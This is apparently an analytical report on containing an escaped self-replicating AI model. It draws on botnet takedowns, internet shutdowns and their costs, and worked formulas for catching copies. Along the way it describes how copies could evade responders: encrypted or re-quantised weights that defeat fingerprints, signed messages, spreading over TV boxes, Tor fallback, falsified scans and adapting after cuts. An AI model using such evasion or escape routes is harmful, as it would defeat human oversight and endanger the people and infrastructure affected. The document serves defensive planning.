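The largest recent takedowns involve TV boxes, cameras and routers, the kind of device on which Anthropic's researchers ran a small model. Many of these devices were infected before anyone bought them. According to CGU (2025), the research site of Claremont Graduate University, criminals installed the backdoor behind the BADBOX 2.0 botnet in the factory, when the device first started, or through an app from an unofficial store. Resetting a box doesn't remove a backdoor that is part of its factory software.

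In August 2025 American authorities took over Rapper Bot, a botnet of 65,000 to 95,000 devices, and charged an Oregon man with running it. The devices still had the security flaws that had let Rapper Bot in, and a rival botnet, Aisuru, reportedly took over many of them. Responders who removed a model from a machine without fixing the machine's flaws could likewise expect another copy to break in.

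Aisuru's operators then used it to start Kimwolf, which spread to millions of TV boxes very quickly. Home routers should have protected the boxes, but many households already had a device that rented out their internet connection through a residential proxy service. Kimwolf's operators became customers of those services and used a flaw in them to reach other devices in the same home. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that dozens of proxy companies fixed the flaw after the security firm Synthient published it in January 2026. Kimwolf broke up into much smaller pieces, but other botnets copied its method.

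On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices. Investigators seized domains and virtual servers, and Canadian police arrested an alleged Kimwolf operator in May.

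By then a new version of Kimwolf was already in use. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had discovered it on 3 February, six weeks before the seizure. Its developers had added a function in response to takedowns of their command servers in December. The new version looks up its command servers on the Ethereum blockchain, and CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that it was still running months after the seizure. The human developers took about two months at most to adapt, and a capable AI model might take far less time.

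On 2 November 2026 Google announced action against XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. It had concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, installed the malware itself and sold criminals access. Google cut ties with the company and took legal action to shut down its domains and servers. Krebs reports that this would probably also cut the botnet off from more than ten million other compromised devices. Ending the supply of infected boxes is a lasting gain, but the boxes already in homes still need cleaning or replacing.

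The table compares the main cases. Sizes are approximate and do not all measure the same thing.

| Botnet | Size | Preparation | Share cut off | What returned or remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Over 5 million machines in early 2011 | About 3 months | Nearly all | Nearly a million infected machines in 2015 |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | Months | All or nearly all active machines | A much smaller successor |
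| TrickBot, 2020 | Over 1 million since 2016 | Months | 94% of known servers | A new version about three weeks later |
| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million in nine months | About 2 years | The whole command network | A new version after ten months |
| Mozi, 2023 | Hundreds of thousands | Unknown | Most devices | Some devices, still spreading it two years later |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others, March 2026 | Over 3 million | Not public | Not public | A new Kimwolf, already running |
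| Sality, August 2026 | About 15,000, down from up to 1 million | Up to 9 years | Nearly all, by CrowdStrike's account | Infected machines; the operator is still free |

### Copies without a common controller

All these takedowns exploited something the machines shared, such as a command server, a list of names, a signing key or a way of finding each other. A running copy of a model may share none of these with the other copies. It can choose its own targets and keep going if it loses contact with the rest. Disconnecting the copies from each other would stop them from coordinating, but each could still spread through its remaining connections.

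Responders also couldn't use an update like Mozi's, because a copy that plans for itself could refuse to install it. Mozi's devices installed anything that carried the right signature. To uninstall the copy remotely, responders would have to break into the machine some other way, and the copy might try to keep them out.

Copies that want to cooperate need a way to find each other. That gives defenders something to attack, as OpenAI found when its agents used a shared software store as a message board. Defenders could read such a board, shut it down or post false messages. The copies could keep impostors out by signing their messages, a safeguard Sality's machines didn't use with their peers. But if investigators captured a running copy, they might recover its signing key from memory and pose as that copy until the others noticed.

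Copies of one model also have the same weights, and so probably many of the same weaknesses. If a message tricked one copy into revealing its location, it might well work on others. The developer could test thousands of such messages on its own copy in private, much as CrowdStrike studied Sality's program before the takedown. Nobody has tried this on an escaped model. The method would work less well if the copies had different instructions or had gone through further training, and a copy that recognised the trick could warn the rest.

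Some groups of hijacked machines would still depend on a few central ones, the same dependence that makes botnets vulnerable. In Guan's worm, for example, the few machines that ran the model acted much like command servers for the rest. Responders would have to disconnect every machine running the model, because any one left could start serving the others again.

Stored copies would also be hard to find. Security software usually recognises a known file by a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents. Rounding the weights to fewer bits changes the fingerprint completely, so responders would also have to look for unusually large files or for the software that runs models. If the model were open-weight, many people would have the same file legally, and deleting every copy would destroy their property.

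### Large and small models

The hardware a model needs makes its copies easier to find and remove, especially if the model is large. A hundred copies of a terabyte model would need 1,300 H100 chips. Companies that own AI chips usually track how busy they are, because unused or stolen time costs them a lot of money. Unlike the owner of an old computer infected with Conficker, they also have staff who can disconnect a server the same day.

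Responders could therefore contact the owners of likely machines instead of trying to find whatever the copies shared. For a large model, the scarcity of suitable hardware probably helps responders more than the model's independence hinders them. This depends on owners cooperating and on responders having a reasonably complete list of where the chips are. It would help much less if the copy ran on servers that a criminal had rented in a friendly country, or if a government wanted to keep it.

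For small models, the lack of a common controller matters more. The 1.3 million boxes in XCPE could in principle hold about 87,000 copies of the model that Zhou and Freeman split across 15 boxes. Each copy would be slow, and nobody has shown that one could carry out every step of spreading outside a test network. A copy would also use nearly all the memory of each box it ran on, so films might stutter or fail to play. But millions of households have kept boxes that secretly rented out their internet connections, and an owner whose film stutters is more likely to restart the box than to suspect that it is running part of a model.

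If responders disconnected 5 per cent of the boxes at random, and no group had spares, more than half of the 15-box groups would lose at least one box and stop. Disconnecting 20 per cent would stop about 96 per cent of them. But the remaining boxes would still hold their parts of the model, and a surviving copy could arrange them into new groups. Responders would have to disconnect many boxes, and keep them offline or clean them, before a surviving copy formed new groups.

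A model that fits on one gaming computer is probably harder to remove than a very large model or one spread over TV boxes. It doesn't need a data centre, and losing one machine stops only one copy. But its file is thousands of times larger than ordinary malware, and a busy graphics processor makes noise and heat, so some owners would notice, though others would be used to a loud computer. If owners cleaned their machines as slowly as Conficker's victims did, half the copies would still be there after 18 months, even if none had spread further.

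## Holding a shutdown and reconnecting

A network cut leaves both running and stored copies intact. A running copy might spend the shutdown searching for flaws in the software around it, or rounding its weights to make a smaller file that will transfer faster once the connection returns. A stored copy does nothing, but a scheduled program could start it months later. A person could also start it unknowingly. For example, a company that restores a hijacked server from last week's backup may restore the model too. Others might restart a copy on purpose because it makes them money or because they don't want anyone to destroy it. People could also carry copies across a border where the network is cut, since a one-terabyte disk fits in a coat pocket.

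Governments could go further and cut the electricity. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes an Iranian deputy minister who expects the state to need power cuts if Starlink spreads widely, because it could then no longer cut the internet in a crisis. A power cut would stop any copies that were running once their data centres ran out of battery power and generator fuel. Stored copies would survive, and the cut would do far more damage than a network shutdown.

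### What to finish before reconnecting

A shutdown therefore only gives responders time. They have to use it to find copies of the model, repair the flaws that let the copies in, and check machines before reconnecting them.

The repairs may matter more than finding the last few copies. Suppose each attempt to spread takes 50 minutes, as in Palisade's test, and one in three succeeds, so the number of copies doubles every two hours. If responders remove 99 per cent of the copies and reconnect, the copies return to their original number in about 13 hours. Removing 99.9 per cent would delay that by only another seven hours. But if repairs cut the success rate to 3 per cent, the doubling time rises to almost 20 hours, and the copies need more than five days to recover from a 99 per cent loss.

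Owners need to install the repairs before they reconnect, because a copy that came back online could learn new attacks from security advisories published during the shutdown, much as Guan's worm did. But owners normally download repairs over the internet, so the shutdown itself can delay the repairs.

### The Morris worm

This happened in November 1988, when a worm written by Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, spread through an internet of about 60,000 computers. It broke into machines running certain versions of the Unix operating system by using flaws in a mail program and a tool for looking up users, and by guessing passwords. The worm damaged no files, but it infected the same machines again and again until some were too overloaded to work.

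The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, investigated the incident. Its report, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), traces the usual figure of 6,000 infected computers to an estimate that 10 per cent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had the worm. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

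Many sites disconnected themselves. Some left one or two computers online to study the worm and exchange messages with other sites. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, gives a chronology that includes these delays, in US Eastern time:

| Message on 3 November | Sent | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous warning with three steps to stop the worm | 03:34 | Took well over 24 hours to spread |
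| Explanation of the second flaw, within Berkeley | 08:07 | Nobody read it for more than 12 hours |
| Spafford's warning | 08:18 | Reached the University of Maryland at 21:00 |
| Berkeley's repairs for both flaws | 19:19 | Arrived damaged; many sites got them the next day |

Berkeley had sent out a first repair before six that morning, but it fixed only the mail program. That afternoon, staff at Purdue University found that the worm was reinfecting repaired machines. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the repair was not enough, but they had not told other sites.

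GAO concluded that disconnecting worked in the short run but made it harder to pass on information about repairs. Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program, says in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that this made it take longer to get everyone back online. But overloaded machines and faulty mail software also delayed messages, and nobody has measured how much of the delay came from the disconnections.

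Most machines were back online by 8 November. Some sites stayed off for more than three weeks because they doubted their systems were secure. Monitoring equipment recorded infection attempts until early December. After a month, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied fixes. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had received conflicting advice and had no Unix expert to tell them which to trust.

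Experts who met on 8 November 1988 asked for a central place where sites could report problems and get solutions (Castro, *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation*). The need became clearer three weeks later, when officials cut the links between the research and military networks to stop an intruder. According to Spafford, rumours spread for two days, partly because the agency responsible called the disconnection a "test". The Defense Department's research agency then set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team.

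### Security teams without a network

Some hospital trusts repeated the mistake in 2017, when the WannaCry worm hit Britain's National Health Service. The worm had not infected them, but they shut down their email as a precaution, so national officials couldn't email them advice. Staff worked with pen and paper and shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

A shutdown today would cut many security teams off from their tools as well as their email. Many teams monitor their machines through a security company's website, log in through a cloud service and keep their emergency instructions in online documents. Longer shutdowns would cause other failures. For example, many websites have security certificates that last 90 days or less and renew over the internet, so most of these would expire during a shutdown as long as Iran's, which lasted 87 days.

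A shutdown would also cut teams off from any AI models they use over the network, just when they had the most records to search. An open-weight model on a team's own hardware, like the one Hugging Face used in July, would keep working. But a large model needs machines with data-centre processors, which responders would most want to switch off and inspect, so a team would have to set aside a few clean ones beforehand.

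Delivering the repairs is easier because most are far smaller than a model's weights. A connection limited to one gigabyte a day could carry many of them, and couriers could bring the rest on disks. Owners would need a way to check offline that a repair was genuine, since an escaped model could send out fake ones.

### What a shutdown costs

The best-known method for estimating the cost comes from *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016), which covers 81 shutdowns in 19 countries. For a national shutdown, West multiplied the country's annual GDP by the share of the year it was offline and by the digital economy's share of GDP. He then applied a multiplier for losses elsewhere, based on a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 others. He estimated that a one-week shutdown in the United States would cost at least $54.1 billion, about 15 per cent of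 the country's weekly output.

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* gives a much lower figure of $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people in a highly connected country. For the United States, that would be about $760 million a day, a tenth of West's estimate. Facebook funded the Deloitte study, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*.

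Estimates of the cost of Iran's 2026 shutdowns also vary widely. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) multiplies the country's daily GDP of $1,016 million by the digital economy's 4 per cent share, which gives about $40 million a day. This counts all of the sector's output as lost and leaves out losses in every other sector. An official quoted in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* estimated $10 million to $15 million a day, including indirect losses. IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* reports the highest estimate, up to $80 million, from Iran's Chamber of Commerce. Over 87 days, these estimates give a total of $0.9 billion to $7 billion.

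Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (*Net Loss*, 2024) argue that formulas like West's may overestimate the cost because it is unclear whether they allow for other causes of economic loss, such as the unrest that leads a government to order a shutdown. Their own statistical analysis of 92 countries gives an average cost of $86.58 per person per day. That figure can't be right for every country, since in India it would come to about $120 billion a day, more than four times the country's daily output.

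The Internet Society's online calculator (2025) uses a similar statistical method but gives a far lower result. In its worked example, ten days without internet cost India $83 million, or 0.03 per cent of its output in that time. The result is low partly because the formula also multiplies by 35 per cent, the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional. That share seems irrelevant to the cost of a single shutdown.

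| Estimate | Where | Cost per day | Share of daily GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | United States | $7.7 billion | 15% |
| ASL19 | Iran | $40 million | 4% |
| Deloitte | Highly connected countries | $23.6 million per 10 million people | At least 1.9% |
| Internet Society | India | $8.3 million | 0.03% |

These methods all use the same cost for each day. But a shop can make up for some of one day's lost sales later in the week, while after several weeks it may run out of money. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that during January's shutdown, Iran's government said many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline. The figures also come mostly from shutdowns that left some services running. A cut that also disconnected banks and domestic networks would cost more.

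There is less evidence of harm to people. West mentions that Egyptian hospitals lost access to online information in 2011, and that Pakistan's shutdown of mobile service around a parade in 2015 affected a major hospital, but he gives no figures on patients. The accidental Rogers outage of 2022, which is better documented, kept some Canadians from making emergency calls and took down the country's main debit-card network, even for customers of other phone companies.

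### Exemptions and early reopening

The cost of a shutdown gives governments a reason to let some users back online. Iran's "Pro Internet" programme grew out of meetings between digital businesses and officials after the January shutdown, according to ASL19. By mid-April, the Chamber of Commerce had confirmed that 91,000 holders of commercial licences would receive invitations to register. Even if a government limited 91,000 connections to one gigabyte a day each, together they could carry 91 copies of a one-terabyte model out of the country daily.

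*Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bitcoin use in Iran recovered from about 20 per cent of its usual level to more than 75 per cent during the second shutdown, while internet traffic stayed below 1 per cent. The data don't identify who made the transactions, but they suggest that very little traffic was enough for a good deal of financial activity, which might include a model paying for servers.

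Iran only partly restored internet access. On 26 May, traffic reached 40 per cent of its highest level that year. Arab Times' *Iran Official Says Internet Shutdown Losses Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) reports that a hardline member of parliament called even this partial reopening illegal. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that users were still complaining of slow connections and blocked apps a month later.

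A government trying to contain a model would face similar pressure from businesses. If the shutdown stopped the copies from spreading, it could become harder to defend, because the public would see closed shops and no sign of the model. The government would be in a stronger position if it had announced at the start what it needed to finish before reconnecting networks.

### Reconnecting in stages

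The fastest option is to reconnect everyone at once. When Egypt ended its 2011 shutdown, most of its internet routes came back within half an hour, and hijacked computers were soon receiving commands from their botnet again. Copies of a model could likewise resume spreading before anyone had checked whether the repairs worked.

A government that reconnects in stages could start with the most valuable services, such as hospitals, payments and emergency calls, to reduce the shutdown's harm soonest, or with machines that can't run the model, which would be safest. The two groups overlap a good deal, because devices such as payment terminals and ordinary phones are useful but far too weak to run a large model. Rented servers with AI chips would come last, although many other services depend on the data centres they are in. If the model were small enough to run on TV boxes, starting with machines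 that can't run it would work badly, because millions of homes would have to wait for checks.

Each stage of reconnection has to last long enough for responders to detect a surviving copy. Suppose one copy survives and responders notice the spread only when there are about 30 copies, which takes five doublings. If copies double every two hours, each stage would last ten hours and five stages would take about two days. If they double every 1.6 days, each stage would last eight days and five would take 40. A slowly spreading model would give responders more time at the start but make a careful reopening much more expensive.

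Responders could shorten the stages by placing decoys in each newly connected network and watching for break-ins. The decoys would be easily hacked machines with processors suitable for running the model. Limits on uploads would also slow the spread of any copy they had missed. Neither measure would reveal a copy that didn't try to spread until after the last stage.

The owner of a machine should at least install the repairs and replace every password and key stored on it before reconnecting it, because a copy of the model may have stolen them. Scanning for large files and for software that runs models would help, but a copy that controls the machine could falsify the results. Connecting the disk to a clean computer and scanning it there would be safer. Erasing the disk and reinstalling everything is safer still, and for a rented server it may be quicker than a thorough search. Few households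 could do either without help.

### Whether anyone could know that no copy remains

A search can prove that a copy has survived more easily than it can prove that none has. Suppose responders think there is an even chance that one copy has survived, and they inspect 90 per cent of the machines where it could be and find nothing. The chance that a copy survives falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the copy was equally likely to be on any of the machines, whereas a model that could choose where to hide would prefer machines that nobody inspects.

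Barnett considers a simpler case, in which a developer has trained a dangerous model, never released it and now wants to prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. He calls this an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof records of the training, someone might have copied the weights before monitoring began, or extracted them by measuring the hardware's physical signals, such as its power use. The developer could extract them this way more easily than an outsider.

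An escape would be harder to clear up, because the copies would be on other people's machines and some owners might not cooperate. A stored copy could also be encrypted, and inspectors who searched every disk in a country could still miss it because it would look like any other encrypted file.

Governments would have a better chance of checking for running copies of a large model, since those need AI chips. Barnett suggests monitoring chips to confirm that they run only approved models. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they were off. Switching them off would also stop every other use of those chips, and it would work only for chips governments knew about.

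Governments would therefore have to reconnect without proof that every copy was gone and keep watching afterwards, perhaps for years. Defenders could tolerate the remaining Conficker infections because the worm's creators had abandoned it, but a surviving copy of a capable model could start spreading again by itself.

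## Worked estimates for three kinds of escape

Computer scientists have estimated how fast and how complete a cut must be to stop an ordinary worm. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red on an internet with 360,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second, so early in the outbreak it found a new victim about every 20 minutes, and the number of infected machines doubled every 14 minutes. The real Code Red took 37 minutes to double. A defence counted as fully effective if, in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks, no more than 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

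They compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders have to find every one. Content filtering blocks any packet that matches a pattern in the worm's packets, so defenders need to find only one infection to block all further ones. If the whole internet took part, blacklisting worked when defenders reacted to each infection within 20 minutes, and filtering worked when they reacted within two hours. To keep a worm ten times as aggressive below 10 per cent, defenders had 3 minutes with blacklisting and 18 minutes with filtering.

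The results were much worse when only some networks took part. With a two-hour reaction time, filtering at the edge of three quarters of customer networks let the worm reach more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the largest carriers worked better because they also carry other networks' traffic. When the 20 largest took part, the worm reached a minority of the machines, and when the 40 largest did, it reached less than 5 per cent. But the 100 largest networks couldn't keep infections by the more aggressive worm below 18 per cent, however fast they reacted. About 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines ran through those networks, but the worm spread over the rest.

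The simulated internet had 11,582 networks, as the real one did in July 2001. Today's internet has about 77,900, and cloud companies send much of their traffic over private links, so 40 carriers might no longer be enough.

### What changes for an AI model

Responders would have more time to contain an AI model. The 20-minute limit for blacklisting depends on the worm's doubling time. The limit would be about three hours for a model that doubles every two hours, and 2.3 days for one that doubles every 1.6 days, as Guan's worm did on average. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic systems could react to worms in time, but people could meet a limit of two days.

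However, responders would probably lose content filtering, the more effective of the two defences, because it needs a pattern that stays the same. Encrypted transfers don't have one, and neither do the tailored attacks of the worm that Guan and colleagues built. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm looks different on every machine, filtering works no better than blacklisting. Responders would then have to find the copies one by one.

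### Three formulas

Suppose responders know of *k* copies and have the same probability *p* of cutting off each one, whatever happens to the others. They catch two copies with probability *p* × *p*, and in general

chance of catching every copy = *p*ᵏ

With 20 copies, the chance of catching them all is 36 per cent if *p*, the chance of catching each copy, is 95 per cent, and 82 per cent if *p* is 99 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of catching all 20, *p* would need to be about 99.7 per cent.

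If some copies survive, the next thing to know is how long they need to recover. A takedown that removes a share *f* leaves 1 − *f* of the copies. Each doubling time *d* doubles what is left, so

recovery time = *d* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*))

If the number of copies doubles every two days, it returns to its previous level 6.6 days after a 90 per cent cut and 13.3 days after a 99 per cent cut. Each further tenfold cut adds 6.6 days.

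Responders might also remove copies continuously, as they find them. While numbers double every *d*, the average copy makes a new one every *d* ÷ ln 2, or 1.44 *d*. If the average copy lasts less long than that, it makes fewer than one successor, and the total falls. The condition for shrinking is therefore

average lifetime of a copy < 1.44 × *d*

The simulated Code Red gives the same answer, since 1.44 times its doubling time of 14 minutes is 20 minutes, the limit for blacklisting. Removal that is too slow to stop the spread still slows it a little. If copies would double every two days without removal, but last a week on average, their number doubles every 3.4 days.

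*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this race. An automated process keeps scaling down the services an agent has deployed, while the testers watch whether the agent replicates itself. Tests like this could measure both sides of the condition for a real model.

### One copy on a known rented server

The easiest case is a single copy running on a rented server at an address known to responders. If the hosting company cooperates and finds everything the customer rents, the cut itself should take between a few minutes and the 80 minutes that YouTube needed to respond in 2008.

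Disconnecting the copy contains the model only if the copy hasn't yet made another. If it replicates at random moments, the chance that it is still the only copy halves with every doubling time. Times in the table start when the copy begins to run and end when the host disconnects it, so they include the time responders need to notice it.

| Time until the cut | Doubling every 2 hours | Every 1.6 days | Every 3 days |
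|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 63% | 98% | 99% |
| 5.5 hours | 15% | 91% | 95% |
| 2 days | Almost 0 | 42% | 63% |
| 10 days | Almost 0 | 1% | 10% |

The middle rows use OpenAI's and Hugging Face's response times from July 2026. The last row uses the median time companies take to detect an intruder, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite.

The estimates therefore range from almost certain success to almost certain failure, and little of that difference comes from how fast the host acts. If nobody notices the copy for ten days, cutting off the server in five minutes instead of 80 makes almost no difference.

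The two-hour column is probably too pessimistic for a large model, because the transfer alone could take that long. But the table includes only running copies. A model could also upload its weights to a cheap storage server without running them there, so responders who found a single running copy would still have to check where it had sent data.

### Twenty copies in several countries

Suppose that responders find 20 copies on rented servers in several countries and try to disconnect them all at once. Past takedowns suggest a success rate of 94 to 99 per cent for each copy. Microsoft disabled 94 per cent of the TrickBot servers it knew of, and the police who took over Emotet and GameOver Zeus reached nearly all of both networks.

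The copies keep spreading while responders organise the shutdown. The next table assumes that their number doubles every 1.6 days and, generously, that responders also find every new copy before they act.

| Time to organise | Copies by then | Each caught at 94% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 29% | 82% | 98% |
| 1 day | 31 | 15% | 73% | 97% |
| 2 days | 48 | 5% | 62% | 95% |
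| 1 week | 415 | Almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

A takedown within a day or two is plausible if the hosts cooperate, but most past takedowns took weeks or months. In two weeks, 20 copies would become about 8,600 if they found enough hardware. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of shutting down each copy, some would almost certainly still be running.

A reasonable estimate of the chance of containment is therefore 5 to 80 per cent if the network is cut within two days, and close to zero if the cut takes as long as most police operations. If copies doubled every two hours, responders would have to finish within a few hours to have a similar chance.

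If responders miss one copy out of 20, the survivor needs 4.3 doublings to restore the old number, which takes about a week. If the number of copies doubled every two hours, it would take less than nine hours.

If responders knew which countries the copies were in but not which hosts, governments could try disconnecting those countries. Egypt withdrew 94 per cent of its routes on the first night of its shutdown, but Iran's shutdown in 2019 left some rented servers online. If each of the 20 copies independently had a 90 per cent chance of losing its connection, the chance of all 20 losing it would be 12 per cent.

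### A small model on home devices

The third case is a small model that starts with one copy and spreads over gaming computers or groups of TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double in "days". The estimates below use three days, with a range of one day to a week. A doubling time of one day is plausible for home devices in general. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that Kimwolf added hundreds of thousands of devices within weeks and had about 800,000 by mid-October 2025, though its program is far smaller than a model.

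Households rarely examine their devices, so this estimate assumes that responders notice the model after 30 days, when it has about 1,000 copies. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching every copy at once, responders would need a 99.99 per cent chance of catching each one. No documented takedown of home devices has come close to that rate.

A single takedown would therefore only delay the spread. If it removed 99 per cent of the copies, their number would return to 1,000 in 20 days, or in one to seven weeks across the range of doubling times. Criminal botnets seem to recover about as quickly, although people rebuild them. A study cited in *Marked for Disruption* (2021) found that most takedowns had little effect on the amount of spam after six weeks.

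Continuous removal would have to keep a copy's average lifetime below 4.3 days, with this limit varying from 1.4 to 10 days over the same range. Owners clean their machines much too slowly for this. The number of machines infected with GameOver Zeus fell by 31 per cent in six weeks, which corresponds to an average infection lifetime of about 113 days. Conficker infections lasted more than two years on average.

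Internet providers could act faster by disconnecting infected customers automatically, if they could recognise the model's traffic. Suppose the model picks its targets at random, and the participating providers serve a share *c* of all homes and disconnect each infected home before it passes the model on. Then only the copies in other homes can spread, and the doubling time rises from *d* to *d* ÷ (1 − *c*).

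| Homes covered | Doubling time | From 1 to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 1 month |
| 50% | 6 days | 2 months |
| 90% | 30 days | 10 months |
| 99% | 300 days | 8 years |

Coverage alone never makes the number fall, but it can slow the spread enough for owners' cleaning to reduce it. If owners cleaned their machines as fast as GameOver Zeus victims did, the number would fall once the spread took more than about 78 days to double it, which would require providers to cover 96 per cent of homes. They would need to cover 99 per cent if the number would otherwise double every day, and 91 per cent if it would double every week. Getting nine providers out of ten to take part would therefore slow the spread a great deal, but would probably not end the outbreak.

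A model split across 15 TV boxes is more fragile. If each box stayed infected for 113 days on average, a group without spares would last only 7.5 days, not far above the limit of 4.3 days. The group would last longer if the other 14 boxes could find a replacement for a lost one.

### Which assumption matters most

To compare the assumptions fairly, the next table shows the effect of improving each one by a factor of two while the others stay the same. Before any improvement, the server cases have a doubling time of 1.6 days and a cut after two days, and the home devices have a doubling time of three days and a cut after 30 days. Responders miss 1 per cent of the copies they try to cut off. The percentages are the chance that no running copy escapes the cut.

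| | One server | Twenty servers | Home devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 42% | 62% | Under 0.1% |
| Half the delay | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| Twice the doubling time | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| Half the share missed | 42% | 79% | Under 1% |

Completeness is the most important factor only in the case of the 20 servers, where responders already know what to cut and must avoid mistakes. It hardly matters for a single server, because the danger is a second copy that nobody knows about. For home devices, noticing the model after 15 days instead of 30 means facing 32 copies instead of 1,000, and no realistic gain in completeness could help as much.

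The number of copies depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time, so halving the delay has the same effect as doubling the doubling time, but the two are not equally easy to change. Before an escape, companies can prepare to shorten the delay by monitoring their machines and agreeing on whom to call. Lengthening the doubling time requires repairing flaws, limiting uploads or guarding the processors that a model needs, on machines that belong to many owners.

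### Where the formulas mislead

The first formula assumes that each cut succeeds or fails independently, but cuts tend to fail together. Suppose the 20 copies sit with five hosting companies, four at each, and every company has a 95 per cent chance of disconnecting all its copies and otherwise disconnects none. The chance of catching all 20 is then 77 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if the cuts were independent. On average, one copy stays connected in both cases, but here any failure leaves at least four. If a court rejected the order for all five companies, all 20 would stay connected.

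While there are few copies, luck can also make an outbreak grow much faster or slower than average. In Moore and colleagues' simulation, the worm had infected an average of 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines after four hours, but 80 per cent in an outbreak near the fast end of the range. With the home devices, some outbreaks would still be tiny after 30 days, and allowing for them raises the chance of catching every copy from almost nothing to about 9 per cent. But about one outbreak in 20 would have at least three times the average number of copies.

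All three formulas assume the model does not react to the shutdown. Researchers dropped that assumption for worms long ago. Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari (2005) studied the worm's countermeasures along with the defence in *Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense*. Human operators can react within hours. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) tracked websites that sold attacks on other sites and had their domains seized by police. After registering a new domain, operators took a median of eight hours to get a site running again, but the average was 59 hours because some took far longer.

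Kimwolf's operators also recovered within hours when the carrier Lumen began null-routing their command servers in October 2025. Lumen went on to block more than 550 servers of Kimwolf and its parent botnet, Aisuru, over four months. According to CyberScoop, a newer version of Kimwolf can fall back on an address inside Tor, a network that hides where a server is, so investigators have no host to contact. If a model adapted in this way after a first cut, the second would be less complete, so responders shouldn't assume the same *p* for both.

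The formulas may also be wrong about growth. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, show that if AI agents work together and larger groups succeed more often, a group might grow only above a certain size. In one of their examples, a group of 16 agents would shrink because it succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts to add more agents and needs to succeed in 20 per cent to replace its losses. A group of more than about 463 would grow. If 1,000 such agents were at large, removing 90 per cent would leave 100, which would die out. Stopping the agents from communicating could have the same effect without removing any.

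That would make network cuts more effective than the second formula implies. It would also make delay more dangerous, because a group could pass the threshold while responders were still confirming the escape. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that current agents are near such a threshold. Their model assumes that losses are constant and that suitable machines never run out, and OpenAI's published data on how groups of agents perform in hacking tasks stop at 16 agents.

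A real network has a limited number of machines for a worm to infect. In the test by Guan and colleagues, the number of copies rose by about the same amount each day at first, then more slowly as the worm ran short of easy targets. At a steady three machines a day, a worm would have about 90 copies after a month, while doubling every 1.6 days would give it more than 400,000. The network had only 33 machines, and the copies reserved targets to avoid attacking the same one twice, so the test can't show how a worm would grow on the whole internet. It does cast doubt on forecasts that assume many doublings.

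A shortage of machines helps responders less after a takedown, because the machines they have just cleaned become available to the copies again. Guan's copies shared the passwords they found, so a surviving copy could return to any machine whose owner had kept the old password. The copies might then recover faster than they first spread.

When an escaped model stops spreading because it has run out of machines to infect, responders can also mistake this for successful removal. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) counted new and lost infections in Hajime and Mozi, two botnets of home devices, for eight months. Both lost devices every day and gained almost as many, so Hajime shrank by an average of 11.5 devices a day and Mozi by 1.3. If the number of machines running a model levelled off like this, responders would have to check whether their removals had caused it, for example by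 testing whether cleaned machines stayed clean.
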